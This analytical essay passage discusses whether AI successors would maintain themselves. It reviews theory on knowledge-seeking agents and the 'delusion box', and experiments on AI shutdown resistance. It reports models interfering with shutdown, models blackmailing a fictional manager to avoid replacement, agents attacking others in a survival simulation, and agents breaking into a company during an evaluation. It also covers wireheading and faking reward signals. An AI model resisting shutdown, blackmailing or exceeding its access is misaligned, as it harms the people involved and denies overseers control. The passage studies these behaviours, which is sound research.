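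If all of these safeguards worked, the system would make a poor successor. Outside monitoring requires someone to do it, and a machine whose rewards ended with each episode would have no reason to order a pump that would arrive in the next. With the equation alone, an indifferent machine could last much longer. The knowledge-preserving AI could repair its power station because its work needed electricity. Designers could even make upkeep the final goal. A machine whose only goal was to keep running the data centre that housed it would preserve itself as a side effect, without valuing itself.

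Indifferent machines might still become rare. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 long-lived machines are indifferent and 10 value their own existence. Each year, 5 per cent of the remaining indifferent machines stop because they find no reason to continue. If none of the other ten fails, about six indifferent machines will be left after a century, alongside the ten that value their existence, even though nobody has copied or retrained any of them.

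## Knowledge-seeking as a drive

A machine that does not value its own existence will maintain itself only while it has something left to do, so it would last longest with a task that never ends, as learning seems to be. Dick expected knowledge to drive postbiological minds, but his Intelligence Principle describes only a trend among societies. Whether a desire for knowledge would keep a single machine going depends on exactly what it wants.

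### A screen of random noise

A traveller who studies a map to find a hotel wants knowledge as a means, and puts the map away on arrival. The online essay *Maximal curiousity is not useful* contrasts this practical interest in truth with the curiosity of a child who loves dinosaurs and wants knowledge for its own sake. Other agents that look curious may want only novelty, or only accurate predictions.

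These agents would respond differently to a screen whose pixels turn black or white at random every second. Even 100 pixels can form about 10³⁰ different pictures, so an agent that wants novelty would almost never see the same one twice and might watch forever. An agent that wants its predictions to come true would turn away, because it could guess each pixel correctly only half the time. But it would be content with a blank wall, which it could predict perfectly. An agent that wants knowledge as a means would watch only if the screen helped with its goal. An agent that wants knowledge for its own sake would ideally watch just long enough to learn that the pixels were random, then find something else to study.

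In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed building curious agents by rewarding them for learning progress, meaning improvement in their predictions. Suppose an agent guesses wrongly 50 per cent of the time on random noise and never on a blank wall. It gets no reward for either, because its error rate does not change. On an unfamiliar melody, its errors fall from 50 per cent to 30 after an hour and 20 after two, so it earns 20 points in the first hour and 10 in the second. Once learned, the melody becomes boring because the agent's predictions stop improving.

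On this account, an agent's interests depend on what it can learn. An encrypted message would look like noise to an agent that could not break the code, so the agent would lose interest in it. An agent that could erase its memory of the melody could also exploit the measure by earning the same 30 points again, and it might do this forever instead of studying anything new.

### Measuring what an observation teaches

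The computer scientist Laurent Orseau made knowledge for its own sake into a formal goal in 2011. Orseau (2014) explains in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* that a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI is not fully autonomous because it depends on a teacher to define its rewards. A machine that had to carry on without people would have no such teacher.

Orseau's first agent begins with a list of computer programs, any of which could be its environment, and gives each a weight. It crosses off every program that predicts something different from what it observes. It tries to minimize the total weight of the remaining programs by some future date. Suppose there are four programs of equal weight. Two predict an empty room behind a door, one predicts a cat and one predicts a dog. If the agent opens the door and sees a cat, only a quarter of the weight remains. If all four predict the same view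 from a window, the agent has no reason to look out, because doing so would not eliminate any of them.

This works only when nothing in the environment happens by chance. Each program on the list predicts an exact sequence of pixels for the noisy screen, so every new pixel rules out about half of the remaining weight, which the agent treats as a discovery. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau conceded that the agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

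Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved the problem with an agent whose hypotheses can include chance. It chooses actions for their expected information gain, which for a single action is:

G(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × Σₕ P(h | a, o) × log₂[P(h | a, o) ÷ P(h)]

G(a) is the agent's expected gain from action a, in bits. The letter o stands for a possible observation, and P(o | a) is the probability the agent currently assigns to seeing o after action a. The letter h stands for a hypothesis about the environment. P(h) is its current probability, and P(h | a, o) is its probability after the agent takes action a and sees o. The logarithm is positive for a hypothesis that the observation makes more likely and negative for one that it makes less likely. The two Σ signs sum over all observations and all hypotheses. The full agent applies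 the same measure to whole plans, up to a time limit.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The agent considers heads 75 per cent likely. Seeing heads would raise the probability of a two-headed coin from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits, while seeing tails would show that the coin is fair, a gain of 1 bit. The expected gain from one toss is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.31 bits. Observing a pixel of noise has an expected gain of zero if the pixel is equally likely to be black under every hypothesis.

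In his 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike calls the 2013 agent "information-seeking" and the earlier one "entropy-seeking", because it looks for observations that are hard to predict. The entropy-seeking agent prefers the screen because the pixel is worth 1 bit to it and the coin toss only 0.81 bits.

Orseau and colleagues show that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that the agent can also learn its environment more effectively than a reward-seeker, because it can concentrate entirely on exploring. Like AIXI, the agent is an ideal that no real computer could run.

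### When an agent can fake its evidence

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares Orseau's first knowledge-seeker with three other ideal agents. A reward-seeker acts to get high rewards, a goal-seeker acts to observe a particular result as soon as possible, and a prediction-seeker acts to predict its next observation correctly. Each agent has a "delusion box", a device that can alter observations before they reach the agent.

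Once the reward-seeker is confident enough that the box exists, it sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step. A probability above two-thirds is enough if it could otherwise expect half the maximum reward. The goal-seeker uses the box when faking success is faster than achieving it. It values success half as much with each extra step, so if faking takes three steps and the real task takes ten, it will try the box even at a probability just above 1 in 128. The prediction-seeker makes the box show something perfectly predictable.

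Only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box. It might experiment with the box to learn how it works, but after that the box returns only what the agent puts in, while the world outside still contains things the agent does not know.

These agents could not die, so self-deception did them no harm. In an earlier companion paper, Orseau and Ring had let agents rewrite their own code. They found that this made an agent mortal in a sense, because it could turn itself into something that no longer pursued its goal. Ring and Orseau now let the environment rewrite the code too, and compared the four agents with a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code.

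A reward-seeker that has fixed its reward at the maximum only needs to keep receiving it. In the simple case that Ring and Orseau analyse, the environment can replace the agent's program with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward, so the reward-seeker's best behaviour is the same as the survival agent's. The goal-seeker may look for a safe place to use the box, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker needs information about the world to avoid danger, but gathering it means making wrong predictions.

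The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, because it could not learn if it became a simpleton. But it does not become a survival agent, because staying intact is not enough to achieve its goal. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death only to make it more timid.

This difference could matter over a long period. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent eventually stops taking that action for good, even if the danger has passed. A survival machine might likewise avoid a warehouse where it was once damaged, and never discover the spare parts inside. A knowledge-seeker would have a reason to check whether the warehouse was still dangerous.

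Ring and Orseau support most of these claims with informal arguments. There are also other ways to prevent self-deception. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard recommends defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world. An agent that wanted clean air would then know that a faked reading left the air dirty. The model has to be accurate. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while drying his hair. Agents with many different goals could avoid self-deception if their models were accurate, so a successor would not need to value knowledge for its own sake to do so.

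A knowledge-seeker might still be able to change its goal to something easier, such as counting every repeated observation as a discovery. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goal. A knowledge-seeker that did this would refuse the change because its later self would learn less.

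### How much there is to learn

An agent cannot expect to learn more than it is uncertain about. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σₕ P(h) × log₂ P(h)

Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the true one. The agent's expected total information gain cannot exceed 3 bits, however many experiments it performs.

An endless list of hypotheses can hold even less information. If the first has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + …, which adds up to only 2 bits. The agent would gain 10 bits if the tenth hypothesis turned out to be true, but the chance of that is only 1 in 1,024, and the average gain is still 2 bits. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses the same limit to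 explain why some agents explore less and less often.

Even a finite supply of information need never run out, because a knowledge-seeker could always find a little doubt left to remove, like the machine that keeps recounting its paperclips. It would stop only if learning more meant giving up something else it valued.

A knowledge-seeking agent with nothing left to learn would have no reason to prefer any action to another. Ring and Orseau break ties between equally good actions by alphabetical order, so one of their agents in this position would choose "abandon turbine" over "repair turbine".

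The supply of information would be unlimited if the agent's prior beliefs had infinite entropy. For example, the agent might want to know the exact probability that a bent coin lands heads, which could be any number between 0 and 1. No finite number of tosses will settle this, so there is always more to learn. But the returns diminish quickly, and increasing the number of tosses a hundredfold adds only about 3.3 bits. The agent could keep tossing the coin forever without learning anything else about the world.

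A changing world is a better source of new facts. If the weather followed one of eight equally likely rules, chosen afresh every January, an agent could gain 3 bits a year indefinitely. But its hypotheses would have to specify which rule applied in each year. If they described the rules only as the result of chance, the agent would learn no more from the changes than from the pixels on the screen. Orseau's first agent could not stop watching the screen because it treated every sequence of pixels as a separate hypothesis. A drive that never runs out therefore needs a constant supply of new facts that the agent does not dismiss as noise.

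Real machines could also keep learning by proving theorems, even in a world that never changed, because a machine with limited computing power does not know everything that follows from its beliefs. The ideal agents have unlimited computing power, so they would learn nothing from a proof. The formula for expected gain does not count this kind of learning, but a measure based on learning progress could.

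### Exploring where some mistakes are final

A knowledge-seeker has a reason to stay alive as long as it expects to learn something. Its expected gain in knowledge is never negative, so it resembles reward-seekers that avoid death because death counts as zero and they expect more than zero from staying alive. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to traps it cannot escape.

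That protection weakens as safe discoveries run out, so a pure knowledge-seeker could be careful for centuries and then become reckless. Suppose an archive offers 3 bits at no risk. A sealed chamber offers 5 bits, but opening it carries a 10 per cent chance of destroying the agent before it learns what is inside. The agent should read the archive first and then open the chamber, for an expected total of 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 bits. Once it has finished the archive, it has no other information left to gain. It would then open the chamber even if the risk of destruction were 90 per cent, because an expected gain of 0.5 bits is better than none.

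Cohen and colleagues prove that thorough exploration is dangerous for reward-seekers too. They consider agents that are "strongly asymptotically optimal", meaning that in any computable environment they eventually do as well as the best strategy still open to them. To guarantee this, an agent has to keep trying everything, because an action that has failed a thousand times might still lead to the highest rewards. If an action has a 2 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 attempts and less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving 200.

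According to the theorem, such an agent will end up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it permanently loses any recurring opportunity to destroy itself. They argue that in the real world this would involve a huge loss of ability, and they compare the incapacitated agent to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen.

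The theorem assumes that the agent cannot find a way to receive almost the maximum reward forever. It also concerns agents that seek rewards, so it does not prove that a pure knowledge-seeker will destroy itself. Still, one agent it covers, Inq, explores by seeking the greatest expected information gain, as the 2013 knowledge-seeker does. The danger arises because guaranteeing success in every possible environment requires Inq to keep taking risks that an agent with a weaker guarantee could avoid.

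Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions for a while. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple simulation with a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the existing optimal agents.

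Culture protects people in a similar way, because a child can learn which mushrooms are poisonous from the experience of people who ate them. A successor would inherit records of many human disasters, from shipwrecks to reactor accidents, and machines could add records of their own. Records would help much less with new dangers. A group of machines could send one member to investigate while the others stayed at a safe distance, so the group would learn something even if the explorer did not return.

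### Musk's case for keeping humans

After founding the AI company xAI in 2023, Elon Musk proposed making an AI "maximally curious". He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour people, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". In the same way, he thought, Earth is far more interesting than Mars.

The formula for information gain partly supports him. People are harder to predict than rocks, and human societies keep changing, so they could supply new information for a long time. A careful knowledge-seeker would also hesitate to destroy the only such society it knew of, since it might later think of questions that only living people could answer.

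Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely turns out well for the flies. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It could instead scan everyone and study simulations, if that took fewer resources. Once it had learned what it wanted to know about people, it might take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

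Musk is right only if humans are the best use of the resources that support them. Suppose the land and energy people use would yield 60 units of information a year if the AI left people alone, and 100 if it built the accelerator. The AI would then build the accelerator, even though it found people interesting. It might keep a few people in a laboratory to satisfy its curiosity, but that isn't the kind of future Musk has in mind.

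Alexander also doubts that anyone could build such an AI, because training can reward only behaviour that looks curious. An AI that explored the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system. If it found complex things more interesting, it might prefer random noise to people, much as Orseau's first agent preferred the detuned television.

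*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites xAI's chatbot Grok as evidence that nobody can yet give an AI exactly the desires they intend. After xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode is good evidence that an instruction to tell the truth can misfire, but much weaker evidence about what a machine that really valued knowledge would do with people. On that question, the supplement argues, like Alexander, that happy and free humans are not a very efficient way to produce truths.

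### Land's will-to-think

The philosopher Nick Land claims that intelligence wills its own growth. In a passage that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land rejects the idea that a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, because this would mean "that values are transcendent in relation to intelligence". He believes that the supposedly instrumental drives, such as staying in operation and becoming more capable, are the only real purposes.

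One of his arguments is that in nature every final value began as a means and then outgrew its original use. Human curiosity seems to fit, since it probably helped our ancestors find food, and people now study galaxies they will never visit. But parental love and the taste for sugar fit just as well. If means can turn into ends, machines could acquire many different final goals, and the growth of intelligence would be only one of them.

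Land bases another argument on a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he currently opposes killing. In Land's version, the pill would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence but might also change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land calls the desire to take it the "will-to-think". He considers refusal self-defeating, because we would have to use thought to decide whether to trust anything more than thought.

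In her *Book review: Xenosystems* (2024), the writer and former AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor says she would take the pill. She agrees with Land that people's values are too vague to apply to unfamiliar things without further thought. But she does not think he has shown that a machine with a fixed goal is impossible, since such a machine might already have thought a great deal and have no reason to change after thinking a little more. It could also judge the pill by its present goal, as it would any other change to its goals.

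The will-to-think also differs from a desire for knowledge. Orseau's ideal agents already have unlimited computing power, so they want to learn but have nothing to gain from becoming more intelligent. A machine with Land's drive might spend centuries improving its own design and pay little attention to the rest of the universe.

A more modest version of Land's claim relies on competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, accepts that a brilliant machine could in theory care only about paperclips, but argues that it would tend to lose to rivals that valued intelligence directly. The paperclip machine would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, which would take time and computing power. If this reduced its yearly growth from 10 to 9.9 per cent, a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at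 10 per cent would be only about 10 per cent bigger after a century, but nearly two and a half times as big after a thousand years.

A disadvantage this small would matter only in a long competition. The essay acknowledges that a machine with a trivial goal might win early and eliminate its rivals, but argues that even a sole ruler would have to repair itself, watch for surprises and control its descendants, all of which require intelligence. That gives the ruler a reason to stay intelligent as a means to its goal, but not to adopt intelligence as a new final goal.

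Competition also doesn't always favour the most intelligent. One reader of the essay points out that ants are very successful, and that large numbers of simple programs that copied themselves quickly and adopted one another's methods might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The essay's argument can at least be tested, because the essay lists results that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training goals while their understanding of the world changes.

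If competition did produce machines with Land's drive, they would need more and more chips and electricity, so they would have a lasting reason to run the factories themselves. A machine that wanted there to be more intelligence, whoever had it, would also have a reason to let a better design take its chips.

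## What present systems show about their drives

Nobody has built a pure knowledge-seeker or a machine with Land's will-to-think, but since 2025 researchers have tested how far language models will go to avoid shutdown. Some have gone quite far, though the tests show less about why. The reason matters for succession because a machine that stays on to finish its work may stop when the work is done, unlike one that wants to live.

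### Four explanations and what they predict

Suppose a model is halfway through a list of maths problems when it learns that it will shut down before the end, and it interferes with the shutdown. It may have reasoned that it can't finish the list if it is off. This is the argument from instrumental convergence on a small scale. If this explanation is right, the model should accept shutdown once it has finished the list, or if shutdown would serve a more important goal it has.

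Reward in training could also produce resistance without any such reasoning. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and a model earns more reward when it gets past an obstacle and reaches the answer. If so, resistance should increase as this training continues, and it might persist even when someone tells the model to stop.

A third possibility is that the model copied the motive from human text. It learned to write by predicting what people wrote, and most people want to live, and some wrote stories about machines that refuse to shut down. If the model copied the motive, it should try to avoid shutdown even when it has no task to finish. It should do so more often in situations that resemble the stories, and less often if its developers change the text about AI in its training data.

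The model's resistance to shutdown may instead come from ambiguous instructions. If it is told to finish the list and also to allow shutdown, it may be unclear which takes priority, or the model may treat the warning as part of the puzzle. If so, clearer instructions should end the resistance.

More than one of these causes can be at work. A model might learn from reward to care about finishing tasks, then reason from that goal in a way it learned from human writing. An experiment can therefore show which cause matters most in one setting, but it can rarely rule the others out.

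### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

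When Palisade's researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate of interference fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Mao reports more than 100,000 trials in total and a peak rate of 97 per cent despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and its position in the prompt, which may explain Mao's higher figure.

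*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team built its own version of the test. The team used a stricter measure, counting anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. It ran about 1,000 trials of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each condition.

| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
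|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until it was imminent | 7% |
| In advance, that it might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown outranks every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that the model itself will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team also tried the last three conditions on o3 and o4-mini, with about 500 trials each, and both complied every time.

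The last row is the best evidence against a wish to survive for its own sake, because a model with that wish would have as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before. The threat of replacement is a weaker test, because the model still had a clear order to comply, which could have outweighed a mild preference for survival. Zero cases in 1,000 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

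Gemini's written reasoning supports the view that confusion explains its failures to comply. Without advance warning, it suggested in a third of these failures that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. With advance warning, it failed less often, but it raised this possibility in 89 per cent of the failures. One reader of the post objected that the warning was clear enough, since someone taking a maths quiz who had agreed to give up their pen on request would not hide it. A member of the team replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because a player who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game early may well suspect that the voice is part of the game.

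Clear priorities would remove both confusion and any reason to resist that came from the task, so the results don't separate these two explanations. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete tasks, and deny ever claiming to have found a survival drive. The two teams differ more on how easily instructions can stop the resistance. The DeepMind team found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own, and it accepts that resistance could return in a modified test.

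In the comments on the post, a critic argued that a model doesn't need a lasting goal to be dangerous, because it could conclude in each session that staying switched on would help with its task. A member of the DeepMind team replied that if people can set a model's goal for each session, they can also add a rule that outranks the goal. This reply is reasonable for a product with users but weaker for a successor, which would have nobody to write the rule.

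Thorstad adds that Grok 4, one of the thirteen models in Palisade's tests, accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown, and that being shut down during a maths quiz is very different from a situation in which an AI could do serious harm.

### Replacement by a model with the same goals

In 2025, Anthropic published a test that put sixteen models in a simulated company, where they could read fictional emails showing that a manager planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Mao reports that when the researchers closed off ethical ways of preventing the shutdown, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs.

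In one variant, the models were given no explicit goal, and the emails said the replacement would have exactly the same goals. An agent that valued survival only as a means to its goals should have accepted this replacement if it believed the emails. Most models still used blackmail. In a passage quoted in the discussion of the DeepMind post, Anthropic reports that some models distrusted the claim about the replacement's goals. Others wrote that "self-preservation is critical" or invented rules that allowed it. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup, but could not tell how much each contributed.

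Motives copied from human writing would explain these results fairly well. The test, with its affair, compromising email and deadline, resembles the plot of a thriller, and characters in thrillers use such secrets. This resemblance also makes the test a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way in an ordinary office.

Mao also describes a study by Migliarini and colleagues (2026) whose scenario is less like a story. A model must decide whether to replace one AI system with another, and the researchers tell it either that it is the current system or that it is the proposed replacement. They infer a bias towards self-preservation if the model invents drawbacks to switching when it would be replaced but dismisses similar drawbacks when it would take over. Confusion about instructions can't easily explain such a difference, since only the role changes. But people defend their own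 jobs in much the same way, so a model could have learned to do this from them.

### Hunger and death on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models in a simulated world without telling them to survive. The agents lived on a grid of 900 squares. Each used energy at every step and died when its energy ran out. It could collect energy, give some away, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

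In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy available. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models each attacked in 50 per cent, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami told the agent, in one added sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

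Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks without the extra sentence may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But the attacks dropped when the sentence called the surroundings a game, which fits copied motives at least as well, since a real hunger would not depend on that description. The samples also seem to have been very small. The published percentages and standard deviations fit six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

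Another experiment set survival against a task. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure to the north. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but it complied in 33 per cent of trials when the only path led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time despite the poison. However, dying would also prevent an agent from collecting the treasure, so even an agent that cared only about the task might refuse. A stricter test would use a task that the agent could complete only by dying.

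The wording of the prompts probably mattered too. The prompts stated that agents would "die" without energy and could "attack and kill" others, and required them to describe their "thoughts and feelings". In preliminary tests, leaving out the word "kill" made little difference, but the rest still reads like the start of a survival story. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing in the models' training data, which they think is full of reasoning about survival. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it without changing that data.

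### Reward at different stages of training

If reward in training produces these tendencies, they should strengthen as a model is trained with more reward. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that Yufei He and colleagues created in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. GPT-4o judged whether the model's response to each task showed behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying itself, deceiving people or only appearing to share their aims.

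The rate was 25 per cent after the model learned to imitate good answers, and 38 per cent after it learned from comparisons between better and worse ones. The developers then began reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, as in maths and coding. The rate reached 46 per cent at step 200 of this stage, but fell to 12 per cent by the end. In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 36 per cent after the imitation stage to 22 per cent in the final version.

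Reward therefore did not steadily strengthen the tendency in these models. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a program that checks maths answers gives a model little direct incentive to protect itself or gather resources. Training on tasks that take days might have a different effect, since an interruption could prevent the model from getting its reward.

The exact rates are less certain than the fact that they fell. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88 per cent of the final model's responses but on only 55 per cent at the peak, which is not much better than chance. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. If the later versions reasoned for longer before answering, the judges may have seen less of what those versions planned to do.

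Some tasks come close to requesting the behaviour. One asks how the model would deal with climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps that people "may not immediately notice". A model that proposes something covert is partly doing what the user wants. Alparslan and colleagues found that harmful wording and similar features of the prompts accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in scores.

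### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, directly tested whether models learn their behaviour from what people write about AI. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of specially written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

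The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations, each with a choice of two actions. The bad action would be useful to an AI for many different goals, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one situation, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The table gives the share of bad choices before any further training. The added documents covered situations like those in the first column of results but not those in the second.

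| What the model read | Familiar situations | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would make the bad choice 50 per cent of the time, so the 45 per cent for ordinary web text may partly reflect a small model's poor understanding of the questions. But removing the discussion of AI reduced bad choices in both columns, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models more likely to choose badly. Adding more stories of bad AI raised the rate by only six points in familiar situations and not at all in new ones. Stories of good AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations they had not covered.

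All four models then received the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When the researchers also prompted them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the good stories still made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with the bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. When the researchers added bad stories only late in training, the increase in bad choices could last.

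This is good evidence that cultural transmission can pass on dispositions as well as knowledge. A model learns from its training text how an AI behaves, and makes similar choices when it has to act as one. The disposition need not be a wish to survive. The filtered model was still trained on a vast amount of text about people who wanted to live, but it chose the bad action less often than the model that was also trained on text about AI. The dispositions a machine inherits may therefore depend more on what people write about machines than on human instincts in general.

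Tice and colleagues trained each mixture only once, and their models were too small to carry out the plans in the questions. The questions cover flattery and deception as well as survival, so the percentages don't measure a survival drive alone.

A model also needs some idea of what would count as its survival. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five models, each to use the word "I" for one of five things: the file of weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that covered what it was and what would end it but contained no wishes or value judgments.

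The versions that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete every copy of those weights. The increase was 52 points for versions that identified with the running process and faced its end, and 8 points for those that identified with their goal and faced its loss. The versions usually became less resistant to losing things they didn't identify with. The dialogues had taught the models what would end them but not that this would be bad, so that judgment must have come from their earlier training. The human text they learned from is an obvious source, although the training developers did afterward could also have contributed.

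The versions that identified with their weights approved shutting down in favour of an identical copy in 74 per cent of trials, but in favour of an unrelated replacement in only 18 per cent. The original models approved these in 47 and 58 per cent of trials, respectively. The versions that identified with their goal accepted an identical replacement 95 per cent of the time. Hao and Ho also found that models with an identity that several systems could share tended to build a successor as their own continuation when they had control over it.

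These choices were hypothetical, but the experiment suggests that 1,200 short dialogues could influence whether a machine tries to preserve one computer process or a line of descendants.

### A character in a story

Boudry doubts that any of this amounts to a drive. He thinks that language models only appear to deceive, and he compares this appearance to a model's declaration of undying love. In his view, evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context and belong to a single self, while a program has narrow targets that depend on the context. He cites Séb Krier of Google, who questions the assumption that AI capabilities must come in "a unitary entity with drives of its own". They think that a model that fights deletion in a test is continuing a human story in which the threatened character would fight back.

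The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, replied to Krier that people at AI companies speak of a model's motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive". Boudry thinks this doesn't address Krier's question, which was whether any one system has drives coherent enough to make it a single agent.

The experiments mostly support Boudry and Krier's view on coherence. One sentence about a game nearly ended GPT-4o's attacks, and one about priorities stopped o3 from resisting shutdown. A hungry animal's drive to eat would be harder to stop with a single sentence.

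But a copied motive can affect what a system does even if the motive is incoherent. When a model has access to an email account, a threat it writes in character can reach a real person. Boudry concedes that imitation of deceptive humans could be "worrying enough". A character could also become more stable if a system kept the same instructions and memories for years. Its wish to survive would then last as long as something maintained those instructions, and the character might maintain them itself.

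### Models without a task

Boudry writes that a language model will "just sit there impassively until the end of time" if nobody asks it anything. This is true of a model by itself, because it computes nothing until a program gives it input. To look for lasting aims in a model, researchers have to keep it running without telling it what to achieve.

Masumori and Ikegami's simulation offers a hint of exploration for its own sake. In a world with two rich patches of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty and the population had reached its limit. GPT-4o agents kept roaming the grid, even though moving used two units of energy and staying put used one. Masumori and Ikegami suggest this reflects a persistent drive to explore. But the agents had to choose an action at every step, new energy kept appearing, and nobody measured whether the roaming agents learned anything.

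A better test would offer an agent two rooms with no energy in them, one familiar and one new, and make it use some of its own energy to enter the new one. A curious agent would still go in to look around, and would leave once it knew the room. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which looks more like a practical interest than curiosity for its own sake.

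### From a short test to a long life

Most of these tests last for one answer or a few dozen actions, and the longest simulation ran for 1,000 steps. A successor would have to keep going for centuries, so behaviour too rare to appear in a test would have far more time to occur.

The tests also mainly measure whether a model will stop someone from shutting it down. Maintaining its hardware, for example by ordering a new cooling pump, is a different behaviour, and a model could do either one without the other. None of these studies gave a model real hardware to maintain.

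In every study, people also wrote the instructions, supplied the electricity, and could retrain or replace the model afterwards. A successor might train its own descendants on machine-written text, and so change the motives it passed on.

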